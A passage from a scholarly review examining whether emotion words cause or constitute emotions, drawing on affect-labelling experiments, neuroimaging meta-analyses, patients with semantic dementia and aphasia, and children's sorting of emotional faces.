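Risk avoidance is also an imperfect measure of fear. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, fear unrelated to the choice led people to avoid risk and anger led them to accept it, but only when the choices concerned gains. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, people who were generally more fearful took fewer risks when they imagined themselves inside the scenario, but more when they imagined it from a distance. So the students might have been afraid without avoiding risks, or cautious without being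 afraid.

Even if the fearful students were really afraid, the experiment tested concepts rather than words. The students produced their own stories, and the researchers counted phrases such as "wide eyes" and "get away" as fear content alongside the word "fear". A silent film of someone fleeing might have worked equally well. Lindquist seems to have agreed, since her 2009 article did not count the experiment as a direct test of the role of language. She and Barrett wrote that thoughts about the world "constitute" emotion, but the numbers would have been the same if the stories had changed the students' feelings without being part of them.

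### Asking people how they feel

Lindquist and Barrett did not ask directly about fear, and so may have avoided changing the fear itself. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, tested whether asking people about their emotions alters their bodily responses. They measured heart activity and circulation in volunteers who counted backwards in sevens or thirteens while an evaluator criticised them over an intercom. The evaluator sounded irritated and incompetent to some volunteers, to make them angry. She gave others the same criticism warmly, so that they would blame themselves and feel ashamed. A control group did the arithmetic alone, following a computer.

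Before and after the arithmetic, half the volunteers in each group rated how strongly they felt emotions such as anger, shame and pride. The other half answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam. The researchers then compared the volunteers' circulation during a memory task in which the experimenter spoke neutrally and gave no feedback.

In the anger group, the amount of blood the heart pumped per minute rose about five times as much in people who had not rated their emotions as in those who had (1.74 against 0.35). Their blood vessels also relaxed, whereas the vessels of those who had rated their emotions tightened, a pattern that psychologists associate with feeling threatened. The ratings made no reliable difference to either measure in the ashamed or control groups. Equipment failures and withdrawals left 102 people in the analysis, 15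 to 19 in each of the six groups, and only about seventy had blood vessel measurements, so the result needs repeating with more people.

Rating their anger changed angry people's heart activity several minutes later, which would be surprising if emotion words only described emotions. But a supporter of the non-interactive reading could reply that the questions made people think about the insult again, as any conversation about it would. Kassam and Mendes favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that the questions led angry people to brood, but had little effect on ashamed people because shame already involves so much brooding. They also suggest that the questions might have put the emotion in a new context, which is closer to the constructionist account, but they tested neither idea.

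The questionnaire presented fourteen emotion words together with statements such as "I want to argue with others", so Kassam and Mendes could not determine which words mattered or separate the words' effect from that of the statements. It was also uncertain whether the "anger" group was distinctly angry. Volunteers in that group liked the evaluator less, but observers who watched the videos without sound could not reliably tell them from the ashamed group.

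### When naming a feeling calms it

Other experiments have people choose or produce a particular emotion word, which psychologists call affect labelling. In 2007 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues scanned the brains of thirty people who were looking at emotional faces. When people chose an emotion word for a face, their amygdala, a brain structure that responds strongly to threats, was less active than when they chose a name that matched the face's gender. Part of the right prefrontal cortex, which helps people control their responses, was more active. Lieberman's group concluded that putting feelings into words can dampen them even when people aren't trying to calm down.

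This experiment was about other people's faces, and lower amygdala activity is not the same as a milder feeling. *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021) cites a series of later experiments, and a 2018 review by Torre and Lieberman, in which labelling unpleasant things reduced bodily signs of distress and people's own ratings of it. It also lists four studies that did not find this effect consistently. Labelling can also weaken pleasant feelings. Kassam and Mendes describe research in which people who labelled the content of pleasant pictures enjoyed them less.

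Attending to a feeling can also strengthen it. In experiments from the 1970s, Michael Scheier and Charles Carver put people in front of a mirror to make them more self-aware. Angry people then behaved more aggressively, and frightened people were more reluctant to approach a snake. The mirrors supplied no emotion words, so awareness of a feeling can intensify its effects without a label.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why labeling calms people in some and not others. Someone who calls a spider "disgusting" is describing the spider, which may help her distance herself from it, whereas someone who says "I'm terrified" is attending to her own state. Choosing between two words on a screen takes little thought, but finding one's own word requires going over the event again. A person's state beforehand may also matter, if Lindquist is right that a word can either produce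 fear or calm it. Because the experiments differ in several of these respects at once, we cannot tell which matters most.

### Naming a feeling before trying to change it

Therapists often ask distressed people to name what they feel to help them cope. To test this practice, Nook and colleagues had 80 people rate how good and how bad each of 24 unpleasant photographs made them feel. Everyone then saw the photographs again. One group just looked, another said aloud the main emotion they felt, and a third silently invented a less upsetting story about the picture. The fourth group named their emotion and then invented such a story.

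Inventing a story reduced unpleasant feeling by 1.66 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.63 when people named their emotion first. Naming alone had no measurable effect. These differences may be partly due to time, since people who did both tasks had to fit them into the same twelve seconds.

A second experiment, with sixty people, set aside six seconds for naming the emotion and another six for changing it. Each person did every combination of tasks. Some tried to reinterpret the photographs as before, while others tried to accept what they felt as a passing emotion and let it go. People again felt worse if they had named the emotion first, whichever method they used, but by only about a quarter of a point. The smaller effect fits the suspicion that the first experiment exaggerated how much worse naming made people feel, though the designs also differ in other ways. Nook and colleagues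 also found no sign that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Nook and colleagues suggest that naming may "crystallize" a feeling. A person who looks at a picture of a hospital ward and says "sad" may settle on seeing the scene as a loss, and then find it harder to imagine that the patient will recover. This would fit a constructionist theory well, because the word would turn an unspecific bad feeling into an emotion with a definite meaning. But they acknowledge that finding a word may simply tire people or reduce their motivation. A condition in which people named something else in the picture aloud, such as the colour of the walls, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

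The crystallizing idea is also hard to reconcile with the constructionist view that people categorise their feelings automatically. If they do, the people who only looked at the hospital ward were probably already sad, and naming the sadness did not create it. The word may have fixed an interpretation that people could otherwise have dropped.

The ratings also could not show whether naming made the emotion more specific. People rated how good and how bad they felt, which are aspects of core affect. If naming had turned general displeasure into equally unpleasant sadness, their ratings would have stayed the same.

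By contrast, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found in 2019 that labelling a feeling helped healthy people reduce it afterwards, but did not help people with borderline personality disorder. Their participants listened to recorded stories, chose labels from a list, and completed only one trial per condition. Naming a feeling might also hinder someone in the next few seconds but help her over several months, as she comes to understand what upsets her. Nook and colleagues' finding concerns regulation immediately after naming, so it doesn't show that people shouldn't talk about their emotions.

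### Emotion words in the scanner

Brain imaging lets researchers study emotion without relying on what people report. In a meta-analysis, Brooks, Shablack, Lindquist and colleagues (2017) combined 386 imaging studies, with 7,333 participants in total. They compared experiments whose tasks included emotion words, such as a choice between "anger" and "disgust", with experiments without them, such as those where people only watched a film. They left out studies that told people to control their emotions, so that deliberate calming would not explain the result.

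Regions that process meaning were active more often when emotion words were present, while the amygdala and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus were active more often when they were absent. General words like "pleasant" and "unpleasant" did not have the same effect, which suggests that the effect came from words for particular emotions. Brooks and Shablack's team interpreted the pattern as support for constructionism, arguing that without an accessible emotion concept, the meaning of a feeling stays ambiguous and the amygdala responds to the ambiguity. The same pattern would appear if words calmed people down, as Lieberman's group thinks they do.

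The tasks also differed. Many studies with emotion words asked people to judge an emotion, while many without them asked people only to look, press a button or remember something. Thinking about emotion could activate brain regions involved in meaning even if the words had no effect. To reduce this problem, Brooks and Shablack's team also compared 23 studies in which people judged emotions with 34 in which they judged gender. Both sets of studies required people to choose a category, but only the first required them to think about emotion. Most of those 23 studies used other people's faces or voices, so this comparison provides little evidence about what anyone felt.

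Imaging studies that prime people with words have the same limitation when they use faces. A preliminary study by Leshin and others looked at whether connections between brain regions during face perception depend on how accessible an emotion concept is and on a person's cultural background. Such a study could show that a word changes how the brain processes a face, but the person in the scanner might not feel any particular emotion.

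In her 2017 review, Lindquist and her colleagues compared a meta-analysis of studies in which people judged the meaning of words with one of studies in which people experienced or perceived emotions. The same brain regions were often active in both. This is what we would expect if word meaning is an ingredient of emotion, but the overlap could also occur if people in scanners silently name what they feel, if meaning influences emotion from outside, or if these regions do something more general that both tasks need, such as recalling past events. The overlap is a correlation between two maps, usually made from different people, so it cannot show that activity in one task contributes to the other.

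Comparing patterns of brain activity instead of locations can show more about what a region represents. Lee and Satpute (2024), in *More than labels*, scanned 25 people who read ten emotion words, such as "anger" and "pride", and rated how pleasant or unpleasant each one was. They used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether words that are similar in some respect also produce similar patterns of activity. Many areas across the brain were involved, so an emotion word is probably not just a label stored in a language area. But the participants were reading about anger rather than being angry, and activity that widespread will overlap with the activity for many other things, so its overlap with emotion is less informative.

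### What would show that the word is part of the feeling

Most of this evidence concerns labels applied to feelings that have already begun. Someone who sees a photograph of an injured child feels bad before she says "sad". If saying it then changes how she feels, the word seems to influence an emotion that existed without it. Affect labelling therefore appears to support the causal reading.

A constructionist can reply that the brain keeps making sense of the body's signals, so the sadness after the word may be a new instance of emotion, with the word as one of its ingredients, rather than an existing emotion that the label modified. Frye and Lindquist hold that the brain uses emotion concepts to regulate people's experiences as well as to produce them, and Nook and colleagues cite an argument by James Gross and Barrett that constructing an emotion and regulating it may not be separate processes.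 The reply is consistent, but it lets the constitutive reading explain any effect of a label, as the causal reading can, so we need an experiment for which the two readings predict different results.

A better experiment would block a meaning before the emotion starts, then look for a change in the kind of emotion rather than its strength. Researchers could satiate either the relevant emotion word or an irrelevant one, expose people to an unexpected threat or insult, and measure their behaviour without asking them to describe their feelings. Fear and anger should lead to some different behaviour, such as retreating or retaliating. If blocking the meaning only made these responses slower or weaker, the causal reading would explain it easily. If people remained just as agitated and unhappy but the difference between fear and anger disappeared, the result would favour the claim that emotion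 concepts are ingredients of emotions. A wordless reminder, such as a silent film, could again help to show whether the word mattered too.

Brain stimulation could test whether word meaning only helps to start an emotion or is also needed to sustain it. If a magnetic pulse that disrupted word meaning at the moment of an insult stopped anger from forming, that would show only that meaning helps to start it. If a pulse half a minute later turned established anger into general displeasure, meaning would have to be contributing throughout. We would expect this if meaning were an ingredient of anger, but also if it were a cause that has to keep operating. Lee and Satpute's results suggest a practical difficulty, since a pulse affects a limited area and emotion words involve many. A pulse that changed nothing might have left most of the meaning intact.

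West and colleagues, who defend the theory of constructed emotion, accept that it would be false if specific emotions formed as usual in people whose conceptual knowledge was blocked or absent. This is a demanding test of the theory's claim about concepts, but the theory could pass it even if words did not constitute emotions.

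## Emotion perception in people who have lost words or concepts

Repeating "anger" thirty times puts its meaning out of reach for a few moments. A stroke or a degenerative disease can cause permanent loss, but patients differ in what they lose. Some cannot find the word "anger" but still know what anger is, while others have lost both the word and the knowledge. Researchers can study patients who have lost concepts to test the constructionists' central claim, that perceiving emotion depends on concepts, and patients who have lost only words to test the more disputed claim that it also depends on language.

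### Three conditions

Suppose a clinician holds up a kettle and asks three people to name it. One, a man with anomic aphasia, a naming difficulty that can follow a stroke, cannot find the word. But he explains that you boil water in it, and he recognises "kettle" as soon as the clinician says it. He knows what a kettle is but has trouble retrieving its name.

People who develop semantic aphasia after a stroke in the left side of the brain still have their conceptual knowledge, but they cannot reliably retrieve what they need from it. Hearing the first sound of a word may be enough to help them, and they cope well with simple questions. They make more mistakes when they have to choose between related answers, such as "kettle", "teapot" and "jug".

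People with semantic dementia are losing conceptual knowledge itself. Giving them the first sound of a word helps them little, and they tend to fail on the same objects whether tested with words or pictures. In *Demonstrating the Qualitative Differences between Semantic Aphasia and Semantic Dementia*, Noonan, Garrard and colleagues (2013) trace semantic aphasia to poor control over knowledge and semantic dementia to damage in the anterior temporal lobes, near the front of the brain on each side. Many researchers think these lobes act as a hub that combines what vision, hearing, touch and feeling contribute to a concept.

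Early in semantic dementia, patients mainly have trouble with the meanings of words. As the disease advances, they lose fine distinctions before broad ones. A patient may confuse lions with tigers, later cats with dogs, and only much later animals with plants. If emotion concepts are lost in the same order, patients should lose the distinction between anger and fear before the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant.

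Patients do not always fit these descriptions. In 1982 Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues reported that people with anomic aphasia had trouble telling cups from bowls and relied on whether the object had a handle. Some people who seem to have lost only names have probably lost some knowledge too.

### Three people sort photographs of faces

*Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* (Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study of emotion perception in semantic dementia. It tested three patients, EG (a man of 70), FZ (a man of 64) and CP (a woman of 53). Brain scans showed shrinkage mainly at the front of the left temporal lobe. The researchers chose these patients because their vision, reasoning and social behaviour were relatively normal, which would make it easier to attribute a failure on the task to lost concepts.

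Each patient received a shuffled pile of photographs of people posing a scowl, a pout, a wrinkled nose, wide eyes, a smile or a neutral face. The researchers asked the patients to sort the photographs into "meaningful" groups, making as many piles as they liked, and did not mention emotion. EG and 44 healthy older adults each sorted 120 photographs, which showed twenty people with six expressions each. FZ and CP sorted a smaller set of 36.

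The healthy adults made nearly eight piles on average, and all but two of them made at least six. EG made three piles and, when asked what was in them, called them "happy", "nothing" and "rough". FZ made four. He called three of them "happy", "normal" and "sad", and he called the fourth "sad", "mad" or "questioning" at different times. CP first made one pleasant, one neutral and one unpleasant pile. After the researchers said she could check her work, she split the unpleasant pile into "not up" and "really not up at all".

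The researchers counted a photograph as an error if its expression differed from the most common one in its pile. Four of the six expressions were unpleasant, so someone who put all the unpleasant faces in one pile would have misplaced half of all the photographs. EG misplaced 47 per cent, FZ 44 per cent and CP 36 per cent. Healthy adults misplaced 22 per cent, so they also put about a third of the unpleasant faces in a pile for a different unpleasant expression.

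These differences are large for EG and FZ but less certain for CP, whose result narrowly missed statistical significance even on a lenient one-sided test (p = .058). Lindquist and her colleagues also compared FZ and CP, who had sorted 36 photographs, with healthy adults who had sorted 120. People sorting a larger set have more examples to compare but also more chances to lose track, and it is hard to say which matters more.

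Patients can sort faces badly for reasons unrelated to emotion, so the researchers gave FZ and CP further tasks. The two patients sorted the photographs into six numbered piles, then matched them to six example pictures of one woman making the different expressions, then sorted them under six emotion words. Finally, they sorted the photographs by who was in them. EG, the first patient, did only the task with example faces. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each person put in the wrong pile.

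| Task | EG | FZ | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sorting | 62 | 44 | 39 |
| Six numbered piles | not tested | 39 | 39 |
| Six example faces | 0 | 19 | 22 |
| Six emotion words | not tested | 31 | 36 |
| Sorting by person | not tested | 0 | 0 |

FZ and CP sorted the faces by person perfectly, which shows that they understood how to sort and could tell faces apart. Telling them how many kinds of expression to look for barely helped, and CP asked why the researchers wanted so many piles. The example faces helped most. Lindquist and colleagues infer that the patients could see that a scowl differs from a pout but did not know what the difference meant, much as someone can match letters in an alphabet she cannot read.

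The emotion words did little to help CP, who asked, "What is anger?" The researchers explained that anger is what you feel when somebody wrongs you, but this did not help either. They report that the words improved neither patient's performance, but FZ's errors fell from 44 to 31 per cent. He had just sorted the same faces by example, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the words may also have helped him retrieve something he still knew.

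### Pleasant, unpleasant and neutral

The patients mostly sorted the faces by pleasantness, as constructionists had predicted. On their theory, core affect does not need language, and seeing that someone else feels good or bad should not need it either. Some basic emotion theorists had claimed that a person first sees fear in a face and then infers that the face is unpleasant. That order is hard to reconcile with EG's sorting, because EG put frightened, angry, sad and disgusted faces together as "rough", apparently without recognising any of these emotions.

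But the smile was the only pleasant expression in the set. A pile of smiling faces could show that the patient perceived either pleasantness or happiness, and basic emotion theorists count happiness as a specific emotion. The evidence for broad categories therefore comes mostly from the unpleasant faces. Some patients with semantic dementia also have trouble judging whether a scene is pleasant. Lindquist and colleagues suggested following patients over several years to see whether the ability to perceive pleasantness fades later than the ability to tell specific emotions apart. If it does, perceiving pleasantness may also depend on concepts, but on broader ones.

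### Whether lost concepts caused the errors

Lindquist and colleagues did not compare their patients with people who had other dementias, because such people can sort badly for many reasons, including poor attention and impulsiveness. This is a fair reason, but without that comparison their study cannot show whether the difficulty with sorting is specific to people who have lost concepts.

Larger studies suggest that difficulty perceiving emotion isn't specific to semantic dementia. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Miller, Hsieh and colleagues, 2011), twelve people with semantic dementia did badly on three tests of emotion in faces. Seventeen people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which mainly changes personality and conduct, and twenty people with Alzheimer's disease were impaired to a similar degree.

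Kumfor and colleagues found the same in *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions*, which also included people with nonfluent aphasia, a degenerative disease that makes speech effortful and ungrammatical. Healthy people recognised 83 per cent of angry faces in photographs, compared with 60 per cent for people with semantic dementia and 56 per cent for people with nonfluent aphasia. In *Processing emotion from abstract art in frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, people with semantic dementia scored 78 per cent at matching emotions in faces, better than the 65 per cent for people with nonfluent aphasia and close to the 84 per cent for healthy people.

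If only concepts mattered, people who had lost them should do much worse than people who mainly have trouble speaking, but the same low score can have different causes. A person with nonfluent aphasia might fail because the disease has damaged frontal brain regions that help with attention or with imitating faces, while a person with semantic dementia fails because she no longer knows what disgust is. Miller and colleagues argue for different causes in different diseases. *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia* (Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies, 2021) cites them for the finding that poor knowledge of word meanings partly explains the difficulty in semantic dementia. Other factors may also contribute, such as damage to the amygdala, which has strong connections with the anterior temporal lobes.

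In *When affect overlaps with concept* (2020), Bertoux and colleagues tested sixteen people with semantic dementia and found that those who knew less about emotion concepts also recognised fewer emotions in faces. They concluded that recognising emotions depends on this knowledge. The result fits that conclusion well, but many abilities decline together as the disease progresses, so two of them can be correlated without either depending on the other. The evidence would be stronger if patients' knowledge of emotions predicted their recognition of emotions better than their knowledge of animals or tools did.

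Kumfor and colleagues also linked trouble labelling fearful faces to tissue loss in the amygdala, and trouble labelling disgusted faces to tissue loss in the insula, a region involved in sensing the body. They took this as evidence that some emotions have their own biological basis. Lindquist and colleagues reply that a concept could have a hub in the anterior temporal lobe and "spokes" in other regions, so knowledge of fear might depend on the amygdala more than knowledge of disgust does. This is possible, though they call it speculation. But if a concept can include activity in almost any region, it is hard to say what pattern of damage would count against the claim that concepts are needed.

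### LEW

Patients who have lost names but kept concepts are more useful for finding out what words do. *Similarity and categorisation* (Roberson, Davidoff and Braisby, 1999) describes LEW, a man who had difficulty naming things after a stroke. He was very poor at sorting colours and facial expressions into groups, and his groups changed from one attempt to the next.

On other tasks, LEW showed the same standard signs of categorical perception as healthy people. When he had to pick the odd one out, he chose by category, even where a choice based on physical difference would have gone the other way. In a memory test with two options, he did worse when both came from the same category than when they came from different ones. He could also judge colours either by category or by how similar they looked, depending on the task. Roberson and colleagues concluded that his categories were intact but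 that he could not use them deliberately, and they connected this to his loss of language.

Words might help with sorting because a person who sorts photographs has to choose a rule, remember it and apply it to every photograph. A silent label such as "angry" makes the rule easier to remember. Without the label, LEW might see the boundary between two categories each time he looked but still have no stable rule to sort by. On this explanation, words influence what people can do with the categories they perceive, but the categories don't depend on the words at the time of sorting.

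The result also makes the dementia study harder to interpret. EG, FZ and CP failed at free sorting, as LEW did, and Lindquist and colleagues did not give them odd-one-out or memory tests that might have revealed intact categories. FZ might have found it easier to tell a scowl from a pout than to tell two equally different scowls apart, even though he put the scowl and the pout in the same pile.

The dementia patients' problem seems to have been different. They sorted consistently by pleasantness and perfectly by identity, so they could hold on to a rule. They did badly even when the rules were written in front of them as emotion words, and somebody who only had trouble with naming would not ask CP's question about anger. Lindquist and colleagues draw the same contrast, describing LEW as unable to retrieve words and their own patients as having lost knowledge. However, Souter and colleagues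 read the 1999 study as citing conceptual difficulties as a possible cause of LEW's failure. If his concepts were damaged too, his case is a weaker test of the role of words alone.

LEW's intact categories also conflict with the experiments in which saying words aloud removed healthy people's usual advantage at telling apart expressions from different categories. We would expect someone with a lasting loss of words to do at least as badly. Perhaps LEW could still activate names he was unable to say, and these continued to sharpen his perception. Or perhaps healthy people compare two labels in memory, which talking prevents, and LEW had stopped relying on that strategy. We would need to know how well he understood the names he could not say.

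### Words that help after a stroke

Souter and colleagues gave the face-sorting task to seven people with semantic aphasia and 33 healthy adults. Because of the pandemic, most participants dragged the photographs around a screen during a video call with the researcher. All used the set of 36 photographs, and the healthy group did every version of the task, unlike the healthy group in the dementia study.

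Without guidance, the patients sorted 35 per cent of the photographs correctly and the healthy adults 63 per cent. Three patients made four piles and the others made between five and seven. The patients most often confused unpleasant expressions with each other, as people with semantic dementia did, but they also often put neutral faces with unpleasant ones. They usually described the piles with ordinary emotion words, which were more specific than EG's "rough" or CP's "not up", though they sometimes used them for the wrong pile.

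The main difference from semantic dementia was that emotion words helped. When the researchers labelled the six piles with words, the patients' scores rose by about twenty points and the healthy adults' by ten. Example faces gave no reliable benefit, whereas FZ and CP had gained most from them. Souter and colleagues explain the contrast by proposing that a word can help a person call up a concept she still has, but can't restore one she has lost.

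Words helped people who still had the conceptual knowledge and did little for people who did not, which suggests that words work by activating that knowledge. We would expect this if words are causes of emotion perception and concepts are its ingredients. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a word contributes something independently of the concept, though a word could be both part of the concept and the easiest route to the rest of it.

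The evidence has some weaknesses. A label on a pile also tells people which categories the researcher has in mind, which is probably why labels helped healthy adults too, and the patients had more room to improve. Three of the seven patients made mistakes when sorting by person, as did five of the healthy adults, possibly because of the online procedure. In about a tenth of the patients' piles, most of the photographs showed the same person, so resemblance between photographs may have distracted them. Souter and colleagues advise caution in comparing these patients with the dementia patients because the testing conditions were so different.

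In the second experiment, six of the patients heard a voice say "ba-ba-ba" in an angry, sad or happy tone, then chose one of those three words to describe a face. They never mistook an angry or sad face for a happy one. They were more accurate after a matching voice than when an angry voice came before a sad face or a sad voice before an angry one, but not reliably more accurate than after silence. Three patients later misnamed at least one of the voices, but they still did better after matching voices than after mismatched voices or silence. They may have used the emotion in the voice without being able to identify it, much as LEW seems to have used categories he could not sort by.

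Emotion also influences how people retrieve word meanings. In *Emotion and location cues bias conceptual retrieval* (Lanzoni, Thompson and colleagues, 2019), pictures of faces and tones of voice affected which meaning of an ambiguous word people could retrieve, and the effect was larger in people with semantic aphasia than in healthy people. Smiling faces, for example, made positive meanings easier to retrieve and negative ones harder. So these patients get some information from an expression even when they have trouble with words, though it could be only how pleasant the expression is.

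At least five of the seven patients in the sorting study had damage in the left frontal lobe. Jastorff, De Winter and colleagues (2016), in *Functional dissociation between anterior temporal lobe and inferior frontal gyrus*, studied patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and found that the anterior temporal lobe and part of the lower frontal lobe contribute differently when people look at emotional body movements. Souter and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the frontal region helps people tell one emotion from another. Telling anger from fear therefore seems to require both stored knowledge and a way of selecting from it, and a patient who loses either can lose the ability.

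### What people with aphasia feel

None of these tests required patients to report their own feelings. Souter and colleagues distinguish knowing that flowers are pleasant from feeling delight at them, and say that their tasks concern the first. A patient who puts frightened and angry faces in one pile might still feel fear at a fire alarm and anger at a rude neighbour, and the two feelings might be as distinct as they ever were.

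The dementia study contains a hint that feelings can survive the loss of emotion concepts. Clinicians judged that the patients approached and avoided things normally, which was partly why the researchers selected them. But pleasure and displeasure could explain this behavior without any specific emotion. Over time, many people with semantic dementia become apathetic, withdrawn and less sympathetic to others. They still react emotionally, though their bodily responses to other people's signals may be exaggerated or mismatched. If apathy set in as emotion concepts disappeared, a constructionist could explain it as a loss of specific emotions, but damage spreading to regions such as the amygdala would also explain it.

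Depression and anxiety are common after a stroke, and in 2017 Døli and colleagues used questionnaires to ask people with and without aphasia about their symptoms. Self-reports by people with aphasia show that they have unpleasant feelings. These reports are weak evidence about specific emotions, because constructionists can describe depression as displeasure with low arousal and anxiety as displeasure with high arousal. They also come only from people who still have enough language to answer. In 2020, Hobson and colleagues studied the relation between communication difficulties and alexithymia after a stroke. A link would show that people with less language find their feelings harder to identify. The causal and constitutive readings both predict this link, and so does the non-interactive reading if people only have difficulty describing their feelings.

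Clinicians have long known that people with severe aphasia can have strong emotions, which observers recognise as anger, anxiety or despair. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein described a "catastrophic reaction", in which a patient who fails at a simple task weeps, swears, becomes agitated or refuses to go on. In 1972, Guido Gainotti compared patients with damage to the left or right side of the brain and found that these reactions were more common after damage on the left, especially in people with aphasia.

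This is good evidence that losing language doesn't leave people emotionally blank, but no constructionist believes that it does. It is weaker evidence that the patients feel specific emotions, because the observer supplies the words, just as Barrett and Lida's scientist sees fear in a fly that may not feel any. A constructionist can say that the patient feels unpleasant agitation and the observer uses her own concept of anger to interpret it. This reply is less convincing for a patient than for a fly, since he has decades of experience with anger and most of his knowledge of it may be intact. If he throws the test papers at an examiner who keeps correcting him, and flinches when a nurse approaches with a needle, the simplest explanation is that he is angry in the first case and afraid in the second.

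The Visual Analog Mood Scales, which Robert Stern designed for people with aphasia, need no fluent speech. They have a neutral cartoon face at one end of a line and a sad, angry or frightened one at the other, with the words printed beside them, and the patient marks a point in between. But the scales assume that the patient can recognise the faces, which people with semantic dementia or semantic aphasia have trouble doing. A patient who marked the angry and frightened scales the same way might feel no difference between the two emotions, or might not see any difference between the drawings. Interviews with people who have recovered their language have another weakness, because people describe the earlier feeling with words they did not have at the time.

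Observing how a patient behaves in situations that call for different emotions, and checking that the patient understands those situations, would provide more informative evidence. Carers already make similar observations when they report a patient's weeping or irritability, though usually to detect depression.

### Separating words from concepts

Semantic dementia removes emotion words and emotion concepts together, so it cannot show which of them the patients needed to perceive emotion. One patient, CP, had lost both the word "anger" and her knowledge of anger, and could not relearn either from a short explanation. If constructionists are right about concepts, losing the knowledge is enough to explain why she sorted the faces badly. The study therefore gives some support to a role for concepts in perceiving emotion, but almost no evidence about the role of words.

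The 2014 article mostly stays within this limit, since its stated hypothesis is about "concept knowledge". The following year, in *Does language do more than communicate emotion?*, Lindquist and colleagues described the same three patients as having "permanently damaged accessibility to words" and used the result as evidence that *language* helps constitute emotion perception. They also wrote that the patients had sorted 120 photographs, though only EG had. The change from concepts to words matters more than this error, because the patients had lost much more than access to words.

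To separate the loss of emotion words from the loss of emotion perception, neuropsychologists would look for a double dissociation, meaning two patients with opposite losses. One would have lost emotion words but still distinguish anger from fear, and the other would have kept the words but no longer distinguish the emotions. Together they would show that each ability can be lost without the other, so neither patient's failure could be due to one task being harder.

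A well-known candidate for the second patient is SM, a woman who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported in 1994 that she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces. She could use the word "fear" and describe situations that would cause it. Adolphs's group later found that she did not look at people's eyes, and that she recognised fearful faces normally when told to look at the eyes. Her case shows that having the word and the concept is not enough to perceive an emotion in a face, but she seems to have lacked visual information, which constructionists also count as an ingredient.

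Patients who have lost words but kept concepts matter more for the dispute about words, and some groups come close to this pattern. *Empathy in primary progressive aphasia* describes people with the logopenic variant of the disease as having trouble finding and repeating words and making mistakes in their sounds. According to *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis*, Piguet and colleagues found that such patients were not reliably worse than healthy people at recognising negative emotions in faces, whereas people with nonfluent aphasia were. But the logopenic patients had trouble producing words rather than having lost them, and the test supplied words for them to choose from. *Differences and Similarities* also compared logopenic patients with people who had ordinary Alzheimer's disease and concluded that both groups were similarly impaired, so the evidence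 is inconsistent even on whether logopenic patients have a deficit.

Studies of objects also suggest that people can categorise without much help from names. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, two experiments in people with aphasia found no consistent relation between the ability to name things and the ability to categorise them, and brain scans showed little involvement of language-processing regions. Constructionists can accept this for objects, because their "glue" argument is that emotion categories such as anger need words in a way that object categories such as apples don't. Repeating the experiments with emotional events, for example by asking participants which two of three short films show the same emotion, would test that difference directly.

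LEW comes closest to being a decisive case. If his concepts were intact, his results are a problem for the claim that nobody perceives an emotion unless the word is active, at least if his hidden categories extended to faces as well as colours. His results fit the causal reading, the view that words are one usual ingredient among several, and the view that people need words only to build their concepts, since LEW had learned his before the stroke. To decide between these views, researchers would need a patient who could not recognise emotion words, let alone say them, but could still match an insult to a scowl and a threat to a frightened face. They would then have to test whether he felt and behaved differently when insulted than when frightened. Even such a patient would have had the words as a child, so whether people can learn what anger is without them is a question for research on those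 who are still learning to talk.

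## Evidence from infants and children

Infants have feelings and look at other people's faces long before they can say "angry", so psychologists can study what changes once children learn the word.

### Learning with words and depending on them

Constructionists claim that children need words to build emotion concepts and that adults still depend on words when they use those concepts. Gendron and Barrett (2018) make both claims in *Emotion Perception as Conceptual Synchrony*, writing that language "does not stop playing a role once emotion concepts emerge". Shablack and Lindquist likewise think that words help people access and use their knowledge of emotions into adulthood, and Frye and Lindquist say that there is now ample evidence for both claims.

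The scaffolding claim could be true even if adults did not depend on words at all. A child might need the word "anger" to see what her father's shouting and her mother's silence have in common, and then recognise anger in later quarrels without it, just as many children learn to add by counting on their fingers but rarely need to as adults. Conversely, a child might form a rough concept of anger from quarrels and only later come to rely on the word.

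If words are only scaffolding for learning emotion concepts, they help cause adult anger but are not part of it. The constitutive reading of emotion instances requires that emotions continue to depend on words after the concepts are learned. Even that would not be enough, since some effects also last only while their cause keeps operating. Proof that children cannot learn what anger is without the word would therefore not establish that the word is part of anyone's anger. But if infants had the concept before they knew the word, the strongest constitutive claim would be false, because they could see or feel anger with no word for it.

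### Faces in the "angry" box

The best-known evidence that children's emotion words and concepts develop together comes from Sherri Widen and James Russell. They gave children photographs of faces showing five emotions and asked them to put only the faces that matched the one on a box into that box. When the box showed an angry face, two-year-olds put in the angry, sad, disgusted and frightened faces and left out the happy ones. Three- and four-year-olds, who were learning to talk about sadness and fear, began to leave out the sad and frightened faces too. By seven, children sorted most faces much as adults do, though they still had trouble with disgust.

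As constructionists expect, children start with one category of unpleasant faces and gradually divide it, at about the time they learn the emotion words. But age could explain both changes. Between two and seven, children also get better at paying attention, remembering a rule and following instructions, and they see many more people cry or lose their temper. Learning to distinguish emotions could also lead children to learn the words, since a child who has noticed that frightened people differ from angry ones has a reason to learn the word "scared".

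Toddlers' vocabularies suggest that children can share an emotion category while using different words for it. In *How do children learn novel emotion words*, Shablack, Becker and Lindquist (2019) note that most toddlers have only one reliable word for bad feelings, "sad" for some and "mad" for others. Nobody knows why, though parents may talk more about sadness to girls and about anger to boys. If both groups sort faces only into pleasant and unpleasant, the word a child has learned does not yet determine which faces she puts together.

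*French-speaking children's freely produced labels for facial expressions* presents a model in which, between the ages of five and eleven, children come to apply words for happiness, sadness and anger to fewer kinds of face and words for fear, surprise and disgust to more.

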